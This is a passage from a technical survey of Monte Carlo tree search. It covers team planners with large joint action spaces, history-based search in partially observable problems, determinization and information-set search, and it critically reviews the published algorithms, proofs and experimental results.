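The distortion may do little harm in practice. Lanctot, Wittlinger and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games*, compared the two kinds of tree in Tron, where two players move at the same time, leave walls behind them and lose if they crash. Each program ran 100,000 simulations per move, and every pair of programs played 500 games on each of four boards. Improving the bonus helped more than modelling the simultaneous moves correctly. UCT with players choosing in turn won 51.4% of its games against all opponents,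 while the decoupled version won 49.1%. With UCB1-Tuned, a bonus that adapts to the measured variance of the rewards, the decoupled version came first with 62.3% and the turn-taking version won 54.3%. In games between those two, the decoupled version won only 52%.

Lanctot and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the good results of the turn-taking trees. The searching player always chose first in its own tree, so it played safely, as if its opponent could see its move. In a team, the same error would give the player no reason to play safely, because a teammate who sees more can only help.

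### When the best play is random

Some simultaneous games also require players to randomize, which UCT does not do reliably. *Comparing UCT versus CFR in Simultaneous Games* (Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, 2009) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins are worth different amounts. The two players always share 100 points, and the table gives the row player's share.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
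|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Paper | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| Scissors | 0 | 55 | 50 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose rock 6.25% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 31.25%. Every action earns 50 against this mixture.

In the run that Shafiei and colleagues describe, decoupled UCT with a constant of 100 settles on playing each action a third of the time. After the opening moves, both players have identical statistics and begin to make identical choices. Each then scores 50 with every action, which is also the equilibrium value, so their averages give them no reason to change. But an opponent outside the search doesn't have to make the same choices, and one who always plays rock would score about 58 against this even mixture.

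Breaking the symmetry alone does not fix this. With constants of 100 for one player and 50 for the other, the first player's shares after about a million iterations were 7% rock, 12% paper and 81% scissors. An opponent who always plays rock would earn 87.5 against that mix. Bošanský and colleagues found that random tie-breaking brings UCT much closer to the equilibrium in this game, though it still does not converge.

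The cause is that UCB1 looks for one best action, but at an equilibrium several actions are equally good and it matters how often each is played. Other selection rules aim for the right proportions. A rule is Hannan consistent if it eventually does as well as the best fixed action would have done, whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Analysis of Hannan consistent selection for Monte Carlo tree search*, note that if both players use such rules in a single-step game of pure conflict, their average behaviour converges to an equilibrium. Guarantees for games with many steps need further conditions.

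A team with a shared reward and a full view of the state doesn't have this difficulty, because some fixed joint action is always at least as good as any random mixture. The difficulty arises again when two teams play against each other. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*, study pursuers trying to catch evaders on a network, with all agents moving at once. The standard exact method treats each team as a single player and uses linear programming to find the equilibrium mixture of joint actions in every state. With five moves per agent, three pursuers and two evaders need a table of 125 by 25 entries for each state. Kumar and colleagues solve only small games exactly, with one or two pursuers and one evader, and use those solutions to guide a search for the full teams. The members of one team could still choose in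 turn, because a program can sample from any mixture of joint actions one agent at a time if each agent's draw depends on the earlier draws.

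## When there are too many joint actions to count

A node with a separate branch for every joint action of $n$ agents with $d$ actions each has $d^n$ children. For eight agents with ten actions each, that is 100 million. UCT tries each child once before repeating any, so a search with 100 runs would try 100 joint actions once each and leave the rest untried. Letting the agents choose one after another leaves just as many joint actions to explore.

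A program that cannot try every joint action can ignore most of them, or use each run as evidence about the ones it has not tried. The second approach requires an assumption about how the team's reward depends on its members' actions. A stronger assumption lets the program learn more from each run, but leads to larger errors if it is wrong.

### Sampling a few joint actions

MAZero, a planner that Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning*, developed for teams, assumes nothing about the form of the reward. At each node it draws ten joint actions at random and searches only among those, with 100 runs per decision. A neural network gives every agent a probability for each of its own actions, and the product of these probabilities is the prior $P(a)$ of a joint action. The program then applies a version of PUCT to the sample and picks the joint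 action with the highest

$$A(a) + c\,\frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a},$$

where $A(a)$ is the estimated advantage of $a$ over the node's predicted value, $\beta(a)$ is the probability of drawing $a$, and $\hat\beta(a)$ is its share of the sample. If the program draws from the prior itself, $\beta$ and $P$ cancel and only $\hat\beta$ remains. Ten different joint actions then get a weight of 0.1 each, and one that came up three times gets 0.3.

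Like its single-agent predecessor MuZero, MAZero searches in a learned model of the environment instead of a simulator. The model is deterministic, so a low result is never due to chance, and Liu and colleagues argue that a plain average is too cautious. They average only the best quarter of the values found at each depth below a node, and multiply the weight of those values by 0.8 for each further level because the model's errors grow with depth.

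The small sample also causes a problem in training, because the best of the ten joint actions gets most of the visits even if all ten are bad. MAZero therefore multiplies each action's weight in training by $e^{A/3}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage, so an action with an advantage of 3 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. In a test with 100 actions and two samples at a time, training with these weights converged much faster than copying the search's choices.

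The method comes with no regret bound, and it can fail because the search cannot choose a joint action that is missing from its sample. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right action for each of eight agents, the right joint action has a prior of 0.43 and almost always appears among ten draws. With a probability of 0.5 per agent, the prior is 0.004 and the right joint action appears about 4% of the time. With 27 agents and a probability of 0.9 per agent, it has a 45% chance of appearing.

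Liu and colleagues tested MAZero on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small video-game battles in which each agent controls one unit. They mention a map with 27 agents and about $10^{42}$ joint actions to show how large the problem can get, but the maps in their results have at most ten agents. On eight maps, with ten random seeds each, MAZero won more often than the other methods after the same amount of experience. Its advantage was clearest on a map with only two agents and up to 70 actions each. That map has at most 4,900 joint actions, which is closer to Go than to a large team, a comparison Liu and colleagues also make. Halving both the sample and the number of runs gave worse results on the two maps where they tried it.

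### Counting for small groups

Ten years earlier, Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, had used the fact that agents often affect only their neighbours. In one of their test problems, ten agents fight fires in a row of houses. Each agent has three actions, so there are 59,049 joint actions, but the agents on either side of a house matter most to what happens there. Their method, called factored statistics, keeps counts for these nine pairs of neighbours. Each pair has nine combinations of actions, so a node stores 81 counts. The program chooses the joint action with the highest

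$$\sum_e \left[ Q_e(a_e) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_{a_e}}} \right],$$

where $e$ runs over the groups, $a_e$ is the part of the joint action that belongs to group $e$, and $Q_e(a_e)$ is the team's average reward in the runs where that group did $a_e$.

The program can find the highest sum without listing all the joint actions. For each action of the second agent, it finds the first agent's best action and records the score. It then removes the first agent from the problem and repeats the step with the second and third agents, and so on down the row. This takes about 81 comparisons. The technique, called variable elimination, takes a lot of computation when the groups are large or overlap heavily.

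The size of the groups determines what the method can learn. With one group for the whole team, it keeps a count for every joint action. With one agent per group, the sum splits into separate scores and the agents use independent counts, as in decoupled UCT, with all the mirroring problems of the loading bay. Pairs are in between, and they fail when agents that have to cooperate do not share a group. If a heavy crate needs the first and the tenth agent, lifting scores poorly in each agent's group until the other agent happens to lift often enough.

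Another, subtler error arises because each group's average includes reward that other groups earned in the same runs. Amato and Oliehoek prove that this does not change which option a group ranks best if the groups share no members and choose independently, because it then adds the same amount to all of a group's options. If groups overlap, the chosen joint action is still within $\varepsilon$ of the best, provided that the shared agents have a small enough effect on the other groups' rewards. Both results concern a single decision whose reward is a sum over groups plus noise. They do not cover the full search, because the bonus makes the groups' choices depend on one another.

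With four agents and 81 joint actions, ordinary tree search did poorly after a few simulations but eventually did best, with factored statistics close behind. With ten agents, ordinary search was only slightly better than random actions, while the factored methods did much better. A more aggressive variant also splits the tree, so each group has its own tree containing only its members' observations. This variant improved fastest but tended to level off early. In a task where sensors track a moving target, the separate trees lost information about where the target had been. Amato and Oliehoek show that this variant may never converge.

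### Adding up the agents' contributions

*MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) makes the stronger assumption that the team's reward is a sum with one term per agent. Eight agents with ten actions each then have 80 unknown contributions instead of 100 million unknown rewards, and every run provides evidence about eight of the contributions.

To use this, write a joint action as a vector $a$ with $nd$ entries, one for each action of each agent. The entry is 1 if the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. If $\theta$ lists the contributions, the reward is $\theta^\top a$ plus noise. After runs with joint actions $a_s$ and rewards $X_s$, the program computes

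$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s w_s\, a_s a_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_s w_s\, a_s X_s,$$

and chooses the joint action with the highest

$$\hat\theta^\top a + \beta\sqrt{a^\top V^{-1} a}.$$

Tang and colleagues call this rule LinUCT. The small constant $\lambda$ makes $V$ invertible, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The weight $w_s$ is 1 when a reward is at least as high as predicted and 0.75 when it is lower, which makes the program less likely to underrate a good joint action. If all the weights were 1, the diagonal of $V$ would contain the agents' independent counts (plus $\lambda$), and the other entries would show how often two agents had taken a given pair of actions together.

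The square root looks unlike a visit count, but the usual bonus is a special case of it. Suppose we give every joint action its own entry, so that the vector for joint action $k$ has a single 1 in position $k$. With weights of 1, each run adds 1 to a single diagonal entry of $V$, and after $n_k$ tries that entry is $\lambda + n_k$. All the other entries off the diagonal are zero, so inverting $V$ just means inverting each diagonal entry:

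$$\beta\sqrt{a^\top V^{-1} a} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda + n_k}}.$$

With $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln t}$ and a tiny $\lambda$, this is the UCB1 bonus, and the estimate $\hat\theta_k$ is the sum of the rewards divided by $\lambda + n_k$, which is nearly their average. LinUCT therefore generalizes the visit count to a measure of how much evidence the program has about a joint action, including evidence from other joint actions that share some of its parts.

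### When familiar parts hide an untried whole

Take the two warehouse robots again, who earn 0.4 for two parcels, 0.2 for one and 1 for lifting the crate together. Suppose the program has tried every combination 100 times except lifting together. The vector for the untried pair is then an exact combination of the others:

$$a_{\text{lift, lift}} = a_{\text{lift, carry}} + a_{\text{carry, lift}} - a_{\text{carry, carry}}.$$

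If the predicted reward is a sum of contributions, its value for lifting together is $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$. Each of the three terms has a squared margin of error proportional to 1/100, so the bonus is $\beta\sqrt{3/100}$, or about $0.17\beta$. The bonus for a pair that the program has tried 100 times is $0.10\beta$. With a separate count for each pair and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the value in the experiments, the bonus for the untried pair would be $100\beta$.

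The program now prefers lifting together to carrying together only if $\beta$ is greater than about 5.5. After one try of each of the other pairs, a $\beta$ of 0.55 would have been enough, so with two robots the program would probably try the missing pair early. In a large team, though, the bonus for untried joint actions shrinks very quickly. With eight agents and ten actions each, 73 suitably different joint actions are enough to express all 100 million as combinations. Once the program has tried those 73, no joint action has a large bonus merely for being new.

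If the reward really is a sum, this is exactly what we want. Tang and colleagues prove that LinUCT's regret after $T$ trials is then at most of order

$$nd\sqrt{\mu T}\,\ln T,$$

where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the weights. The number of joint actions does not appear. The bound applies to one node with fixed contributions, however, and says nothing about the drift inside a tree. If the reward depends on teamwork, as with the crate, the additive estimate can remain wrong no matter how many runs the program makes.

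MALinZero's experiments also use a different rule from the one in the theorem. It replaces $\beta$ with $c\,P(a)$ times the trace of $V$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. Tang and colleagues intend this to play the role of $\sqrt{N}$ in PUCT and state that the rule becomes PUCT for a single agent. But in that case, with weights of 1, the trace is about $N$ and the bonus is about

$$c\,P(a)\,\frac{N}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

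For an action that receives half of the visits, this grows tenfold between 100 and 10,000 visits, while PUCT's bonus shrinks to about a tenth. In a long search, the prior would increasingly determine where the runs go. The experiments use at most 100 runs per decision, so the effect may be small there, but it should be checked before running longer searches.

Finding the highest score among 100 million joint actions is also hard, because the square root in the bonus doesn't split into one term per agent. Tang and colleagues propose an approximation that reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, but their proof is for choosing a set of joint actions, and the search needs only one. In practice, each node starts with a few sampled joint actions and adds others that score well under the rule until it has a fixed number. After that, the search can choose only among those.

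### Changes by one agent and by two

*NonZero* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find gains that require agents to coordinate. Its planner keeps a short list of joint actions at each node and looks for improvements by changing the action of one agent or of two agents together. With eight agents and ten actions each, a joint action has 72 neighbours that differ in one agent's action and 2,268 that differ in two, for a total of 2,340 out of 100 million possible joint actions.

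Let $R$ be the predicted reward, $a^{u}$ the joint action after one agent makes change $u$, and $a^{u,v}$ the joint action after a second agent also makes change $v$. The score for a single change is the gain $R(a^{u}) - R(a)$. For a pair of changes, NonZero also calculates

$$R(a^{u,v}) - R(a^{u}) - R(a^{v}) + R(a),$$

which is the part of the joint gain that the two separate gains do not explain. If both robots are carrying parcels, switching either of them to lifting loses 0.2. The score for the pair is $1 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.4 = 1$, and adding the two separate losses gives the true gain of 0.6. Agent-by-agent rollout gets stuck at exactly this point because it looks only at single changes.

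The pair score also fails when a crate needs three robots. The team earns 0.6 if all three carry, 0.4 if one tries to lift and 0.2 if two do. The interaction score for any two of them is $0.2 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.6 = 0$, and the team finds the reward of 1 only when all three switch from carrying to lifting.

The guarantee has the same limit. NonUCT, the rule for proposing changes, has an expected regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This regret counts the rounds in which the current joint action is not a local optimum, which is a joint action that no change by one or two agents can improve by more than a small tolerance. Three robots carrying parcels are at a local optimum, so they add nothing to this regret even though the team could get a much higher reward. The average regret falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof also treats changes as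 small steps through a continuous space, which is a questionable model of agents that switch between separate actions. Tang and colleagues also prove that NonUCT has an exponential advantage over UCB, but they compare UCB on arbitrary rewards with NonUCT on rewards that fit NonUCT's model.

That model predicts the reward of a joint action by adding up a score for each agent and applying the function asinh, which compresses large values but never changes their order. If switching either robot to lifting lowers the sum, switching both lowers it further, and asinh cannot reverse this. The model can therefore predict a higher reward for lifting together than for not lifting only if it wrongly predicts a gain from at least one robot lifting alone. NonZero also has a more flexible network that predicts rewards from all the agents' actions and could represent the crate example correctly. But the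 published procedure uses that network to train the simpler model, then selects the listed joint action with the highest prediction from the simpler model. This selection step has no visit-count bonus. The pseudocode also calculates scores for changes to joint actions but has no step that adds the changed joint actions to the list, so anyone implementing the method has to supply one.

### Matrix games and StarCraft

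Both papers use the same matrix games, in which all agents choose an action at the same time and receive a shared reward from a table. The scores below are for the largest games, which have eight agents with ten actions each. QMIX, a widely used learning method without tree search, assumes that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises.

| Game and number of steps | QMIX | MAZero | MALinZero | NonZero |
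|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 1,000 | 612.7 | 618.8 | 637.1 | 641.3 |
| Additive, 2,000 | 679.4 | 692.7 | 705.2 | 712.4 |
| "Non-linear", 1,000 | 558.7 | 615.2 | 630.1 | 637.2 |
| "Non-linear", 2,000 | 648.2 | 672.3 | 693.4 | 697.1 |

MALinZero scores 2 to 3% higher than MAZero, and NonZero scores about 3 to 4% higher than MAZero. The second paper reports an improvement of up to 14%, which is roughly NonZero's lead over QMIX in the third row. NonZero leads MALinZero by at most about 1%, and the reported spread of each score is around 16 points, so these games don't show that NonZero is better. The second paper repeats the earlier baseline scores and leaves MALinZero out of the comparison.

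A bigger problem is that the games contain no teamwork to discover. In the additive version, the reward is the sum of the agents' action numbers, and the "non-linear" version only adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 2.6. These conditions are ideal for MALinZero's assumption, but they make one of NonZero's tests hard to interpret. Removing the two-agent term lowered NonZero's scores in two matrix games. The true interaction between any two agents in a sum is zero, so the term cannot have helped by discovering gains from teamwork.

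The StarCraft results are more impressive. On three SMAC maps, MALinZero won more than 95% of its battles and NonZero more than 96%, and each needed 50 to 70% fewer steps than MAZero to reach the same winning rate. On three maps from SMACv2, a harder version with random starting positions and mixed types of units, both papers report winning rates close to twice those of the baselines. Each result comes from three random seeds. MAZero also ran with seven sampled joint actions per node instead of the ten in its paper, which may have put it at a disadvantage. StarCraft battles reward cooperation, for example when several units fire at the same enemy, so an additive estimate can evidently be useful even where it is not exactly right, possibly because the search needs only a good ranking of a few joint actions.

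### What the agents need to see

All four planners search with the whole team's information. Amato and Oliehoek assume that the agents share every observation instantly, without error or any penalty for communicating. The team doesn't need a central computer, because each agent can run the same search with the same random numbers and carry out its own part of the result. But every agent needs everyone's observations, so two robots that can see only their own aisles could not run this search.

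MAZero, MALinZero and NonZero combine the recent observations of all agents in their learned models, so their agents can't search separately either. But they also train a policy network that chooses each agent's action from that agent's own observations. Liu and colleagues tested MAZero's agents using only this network, with no search and no communication. On average, the agents kept about 90% of their performance. On the worst map, which has two agents, the win rate fell from 95% to 62%.

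Agents trained with MALinZero or NonZero could act separately in the same way, though MAZero's 90% figure may not hold for them. They would then choose actions without the bonus, and LinUCT or NonUCT could help them only through what the network had learned from earlier searches.

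## What to count when the state is hidden

UCT stores its counts at states, so an agent that cannot see the state cannot look up the right counts when it has to act. The counts must instead be indexed by something the agent can recognize.

A single robot at a loading dock can fetch a crate that is equally likely to be in the left or the right aisle, but it cannot see which. It has three options. It can carry parcels instead, which earns 0.6 and ends the task. It can drive to the fork between the aisles and pick one, which earns 1 if the crate is there and 0 if it isn't. Or it can scan before driving to the fork, which reduces its reward by 0.1 but identifies the correct aisle 80% of the time. Driving without a scan is worth 0.5 on average and scanning first is worth $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, so the robot should scan.

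This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the one-agent version of the Dec-POMDP.

### Counting histories

The robot cannot see the state, but it always knows its own local history. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, built a search tree with one node per history. Their algorithm, POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), stores a visit count $N(h)$ for each history $h$, and a count $N(ha)$ and an average reward $V(ha)$ for each action $a$ after it. One simulated run goes like this:

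1. The program draws a state from its belief, which is its estimate of how likely each state is. It stores the belief as a collection of sample states called particles. Suppose the particle it draws has the crate in the left aisle.
2. At the current history, the program takes the action with the highest
$$V(ha) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}.$$
Suppose this is the scan.
3. The simulator returns an observation along with the next state and the reward. Suppose the scan is wrong this time and reads "right". The run moves to the node for the history "scan, right".
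4. The program selects again with that node's counts. Say the node has 50 visits, of which 40 went to the right aisle with an average of 0.8 and 10 to the left aisle with an average of 0.2. With $c = 1$ the scores are about 1.11 and 0.83, so the program picks the right aisle and receives 0.
5. The program updates every node on the path. The right aisle's average at this node falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

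The program treats a history that is not yet in the tree as ordinary UCT treats a new state.

In the simulator, the crate was on the left, but the program chose the aisle from statistics that combine all the runs in which the scan read "right". It therefore cannot learn to pick the correct aisle every time, and neither could the real robot. With enough runs, the averages at the dock approach 0.6 for parcels, 0.5 for driving and 0.7 for scanning.

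After the real robot acts, the program keeps the branch that matches what happened and discards the rest of the tree. To update the belief, it draws particles, runs each through the simulator with the action the robot took, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. Suppose the real scan reads "left" and the program draws 1,000 particles, half with the crate on each side. About 400 of the 500 "left" particles and 100 of the 500 "right" ones produce a "left" reading. About 80% of the particles it keeps therefore have the crate on the left, which matches the result from Bayes' theorem.

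This method discards most particles when the real observation was unlikely. If the observation had a probability of one in a thousand, the program throws away about 999 particles for each one it keeps. After a long task, the collection may contain no state close to the true one. Silver and Veness therefore add altered copies of existing particles. In their version of Battleship, for example, the program swaps two ships or moves a few of them and keeps the new arrangement if it is legal.

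They set the exploration constant $c$ to the difference between the highest total reward the planner achieves with $c = 0$ and the lowest total reward from plain rollouts. This applies the full-range rule using a measured range instead of a theoretical one.

POMCP worked well on problems far too large for exact methods. It scored 20.0 on a task with 247,808 states in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, using one second of planning per action. Plain rollouts without a tree scored 8.7, and an offline planner that had an explicit model and about 1,000 seconds to prepare scored 21.6. In a version of Pac-Man where the player senses only its surroundings, POMCP without hand-written knowledge scored about 260 and plain rollouts 130. But in Battleship the tree helped very little. Silver and Veness explain that the possible shots differ little in value while the results of individual runs vary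 a lot, so the program must try each shot many times before it can tell which is better.

### How quickly the counts thin out

The Pac-Man game has 4 actions and 1,024 possible observations, so each step multiplies the number of histories by up to 4,096. There are almost 17 million possible histories after two steps and 69 billion after three. If 100,000 runs were spread evenly, each one-step history would get about 24 visits, but only 1 in 168 two-step histories would get any.

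The real numbers are less extreme, because many observations are impossible in a given position and UCT concentrates on good actions. Suppose the search always takes the same action and only 20 equally likely observations can follow each step. The 100,000 runs still leave only 5,000 per history after one step, 250 after two, about 12 after three and less than one after four.

With continuous observations, such as a distance reading, the same history almost never repeats. Every node below the first action then has one visit, and the search amounts to plain rollouts. A common remedy, progressive widening, limits the number of observations below an action. POMCPOW, a 2018 successor to POMCP, uses it. If the limit is $8\sqrt{N}$ for an action with $N$ visits, an action with 5,000 visits has at most about 566 branches, with an average of about nine visits each.

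A more drastic remedy is to ignore the observations. *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) describes open-loop search, in which a node stands for a sequence of actions and everything that could have happened along the way. The Pac-Man game has only 64 sequences of three actions, so 100,000 runs give each about 1,560 visits. But the plan can't react to what the agent observes. In the crate example, an open-loop search has one node for the fork after a scan, so its choice of aisle can't depend on the reading. It therefore values the scan at $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and would carry parcels instead.

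Low visit counts are a particular problem when rewards come late. According to *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on robot planning, few of POMCP's rollouts receive any reward in complex tasks with long horizons. If every action's average is zero, only the bonus distinguishes the actions, and it divides the runs evenly among them.

### What the guarantee rests on

Silver and Veness prove that $V(h)$ converges to the best achievable value if the belief is exactly right. They treat each history as a state in an ordinary Markov decision process and show that drawing hidden states from the true belief produces histories with the same probabilities as simulating that process directly. They then apply Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT, in which Shah and colleagues found a gap in 2019. The convergence rate in Silver and Veness's theorem, an error of order $\log N(h)/N(h)$, therefore has no valid proof.

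Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, apply the same fix as for UCT, a polynomial bonus, scaled by the largest total reward still possible from each depth. They bound the error after any finite number of runs, provided that each action has finitely many possible observations and none of them is extremely rare. For continuous observations, they group nearby readings into cells and add a second error term for the grouping. If the observation has $k$ dimensions, halving this term takes roughly $2^k$ times as many cells even under favourable assumptions, which means twice as many for a single distance reading and about 1,000 times as many for ten sensors.

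The experiment shows how loose such bounds still are. On a small navigation problem with 5,000 runs per decision, the 90% confidence bound on the error was 2.02, while the total reward over the planning horizon could be at most about 2.85. Over 100 episodes, the new planner scored 6.04 on average and POMCPOW scored 6.09, so the polynomial bonus made no visible difference. The analysis also takes the particles as given. If none of them is close to the true state, more runs only make the estimates more precise for the wrong states.

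Some newer planners add neural networks, which can introduce another error of this kind. BetaZero (2024) gives its networks only the mean and standard deviation of the particles' features. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) argues that such summaries can lose information the decision depends on. For example, one robot might believe that two aisles are equally likely to be both blocked or both clear. Another might know that exactly one is blocked and consider each equally likely to be the blocked one. In both cases each aisle has a 50% chance of being blocked, so the means and standard deviations are identical, but only the second robot knows that there is a way through.

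### Searching as if the state were visible

One way to avoid very low visit counts is determinization, also called Perfect Information Monte Carlo. The program samples a full state, runs ordinary UCT as if the agent could see that state, and repeats this for many samples. It then adds up the results for each first action. The search trees don't branch on observations, so they have fewer nodes to divide the visits among.

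It goes wrong in the crate example. Whether the sampled state has the crate on the left or the right, the search finds that the robot can drive to the fork, turn toward the crate and earn 1.

| First action | Value if crate is left | Value if crate is right | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry parcels | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drive to the fork | 1 (turn left) | 1 (turn right) | 1 | 0.5 |
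| Scan, then drive | 0.9 (turn left) | 0.9 (turn right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The program sends the robot to the fork without a scan, which is the worst of the three choices. At the fork, half of the searches return left and half return right. This mistake, called strategy fusion, comes from averaging two strategies that the robot can't both follow, because it would have to act differently in states it can't tell apart. More samples or more runs per sample don't help, because every entry in the table is correct for its own state.

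*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) cites Russell and Norvig's description of the method as "averaging over clairvoyance". A player who already knows everything gains nothing from more information, so in the search the scan only loses 0.1.

Despite this, determinization has worked well in practice. The program GIB used it to play bridge at the level of human experts, and a 2009 program based on related ideas won about 35% of its games of Klondike solitaire, more than twice the estimated rate for people. The method does well when the hidden information comes out soon anyway, or when the same action is good in most of the possible states. It is also easy to build from an existing planner, which is why *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses it to plan with game rules that a language model has written as code. According to that paper,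 a search over information sets would be the natural refinement, and its advantage would be clearest in games where the whole task is to find out the hidden state, as in the crate example. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) uses sampled states in a card game because more rigorous methods would have to list every state consistent with what the player has seen.

### One node per information set

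An information set is the set of states that a player cannot tell apart at a given moment. Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search (ISMCTS), developed by Cowling and colleagues, uses these sets as the nodes of its tree. It samples a new state for every run, as POMCP does, but all runs share one tree. In the crate example, the fork without a scan is a single node. Runs with the crate on either side update the same two averages, which both settle near 0.5.

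For a single agent with perfect memory, this is much the same as counting histories. ISMCTS adds a way to handle other players whose legal actions depend on what is hidden. If an opponent holds an ace in only a few of the possible deals, the tree needs a branch for "play the ace", but the program can take that branch only in runs that sampled one of those deals.

Ordinary UCT handles such rare actions badly. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hidden states, and in each the opponent has one ordinary action and one special action that exists in no other state. Each special action is worth 0.5 less to the opponent than the ordinary one. After 1,000 visits to the node, each special action has been available about 10 times, but the bonus formula counts the other 990 visits as times the program passed it over. With an exploration constant of 0.7, about 80% of the first 1,000 visits go to special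 actions.

Cowling and colleagues therefore replace the parent's visit count with an availability count. The opponent's action is the one with the highest

$$\bar X_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_a}{n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ is still the action's visit count and $m_a$ is the number of visits to the node in which the action was legal. In the example, the share of special actions in the first 1,000 visits falls from about 80% to about 40%. Over 10,000 visits it is about 8%, compared with 17% under the ordinary rule. The program still keeps only one average per action, so it can't learn that an action is good in one hidden state and bad in another.

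### Three games

Cowling and colleagues tested ISMCTS against determinized UCT in three games, with 10,000 runs per decision. The first was a board game based on *The Lord of the Rings*, in which players see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. ISMCTS was clearly stronger in this game, partly because it put all its runs into one deep tree. Each ISMCTS run took two to four times as long, so it was slightly weaker with one second per move, but it was significantly stronger with three seconds or more. ISMCTS also played 64 games against seven experienced human players and won 30 of them.

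The second game was Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Over 5,000 deals, determinized UCT won 43.6% of its games and ISMCTS 42.3%. A version of UCT that could see all the cards won 56.5%. ISMCTS probably failed to beat determinized UCT because of the same thinning as before. In any one deal, the two opponents have about 88 different opening plays between them, but 1,000 sampled deals contain about 1,500. The program tries every new action before it compares any, so most runs got no further than the opponent's first free choice. Availability counts correct the bonus for actions that come up repeatedly, but can't help with actions the program has never seen.

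In the third game, players try to get four in a row on a 4 by 4 board without seeing each other's marks. A version of ISMCTS with a separate tree for each player beat determinized UCT at 10,000 runs, but was weaker when each had more than 1.5 seconds per move. Cowling and colleagues attribute this to the fact that every sampled state contains the searching player's true position, so the simulated opponent in effect plays as if it knew that position. Given enough time, the search evaluates the game as lost against such an opponent and picks moves at random. A builder whose program gets worse with more computing time should check whether its simulated opponents are using information that real opponents wouldn't have.

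### Combining the shared tree with a neural network

ISMCTS takes a lot of computation with an AlphaZero-style network. The prior in PUCT depends on the sampled state, which changes with every run, so the program has to call the network at every node on the path instead of only at the new one. With 100 runs and an average depth of six, that is 600 calls.

*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) samples five states once and uses them for the whole search. Every run follows one path in a shared tree, drops any state in which the path is illegal, and averages the network's outputs over the states that remain. A search of 100 runs therefore makes at most 500 network calls at any depth. In a 9×9 version of Go where players can't see the opponent's stones, MAPLE won 88% of its games against a pool of opponents. AlphaZe\*\*, which searches each of the five states separately, won 59% against the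 same pool.

Part of the gain came from choosing better states. MAPLE trains a second network to pick the five most plausible states out of 50 candidates. With five random states instead, it won 77% of its games in Go. In Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden stones on an 11×11 board, the full method won 82%, separate searches won 68%, and the shared tree with random states won 61%. A shared tree may be worse than separate searches if the sampled states are poor. The opponent pool consisted of earlier versions of the same three programs, so these results are weak evidence of how MAPLE would do against other kinds of opponents.

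### An opponent who adapts

Counting visits at information sets removes strategy fusion at the player's own decisions, but it does not lead to equilibrium play in a game against an opponent. Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling (2015) found in *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* that ISMCTS can become more exploitable with more search time, meaning that an ideal opponent could gain more against it.

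They explain one cause with a small game, retold here as a story about a smuggler and a guard. The guard is on duty half of the time, and the smuggler must choose the north or the south gate without knowing whether the guard is there. If the guard is off duty, the smuggler gets 1 at the north gate and 0 at the south gate. If the guard is on duty, the guard picks one gate to watch, and the smuggler gets 0 at that gate and 3 at the other.

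When a search starts as the guard comes on duty, the two gates look identical, so it recommends watching each half of the time. But then the smuggler always takes the north gate and earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.25$ on average. The guard should instead watch the north gate two-thirds of the time, which reduces the smuggler's average to 1 at either gate. The right choice depends on the payoff of a situation that the guard knows has not occurred, because that payoff influenced the smuggler's decision. Researchers call this non-locality, and it persists even if the search samples hidden states with exactly the right probabilities.

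Lisý and colleagues' method starts its runs at the beginning of the game, so some runs pass through the case without a guard. It replaces the visit-count bonus with a rule based on regret, and it does converge to an equilibrium. With enough time per move, it drew with or beat ISMCTS in all three of their test games.

Tuning the exploration constant doesn't solve the problem. *Student of Games* (2021) tried ISMCTS with a range of settings in poker, and even with the best setting, an ideal opponent could win 0.465 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger forced bet). The search can still be useful against ordinary opponents. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) applied UCT with counts at information sets to Texas Hold'em and quickly found a reasonably strong strategy, though not an equilibrium.

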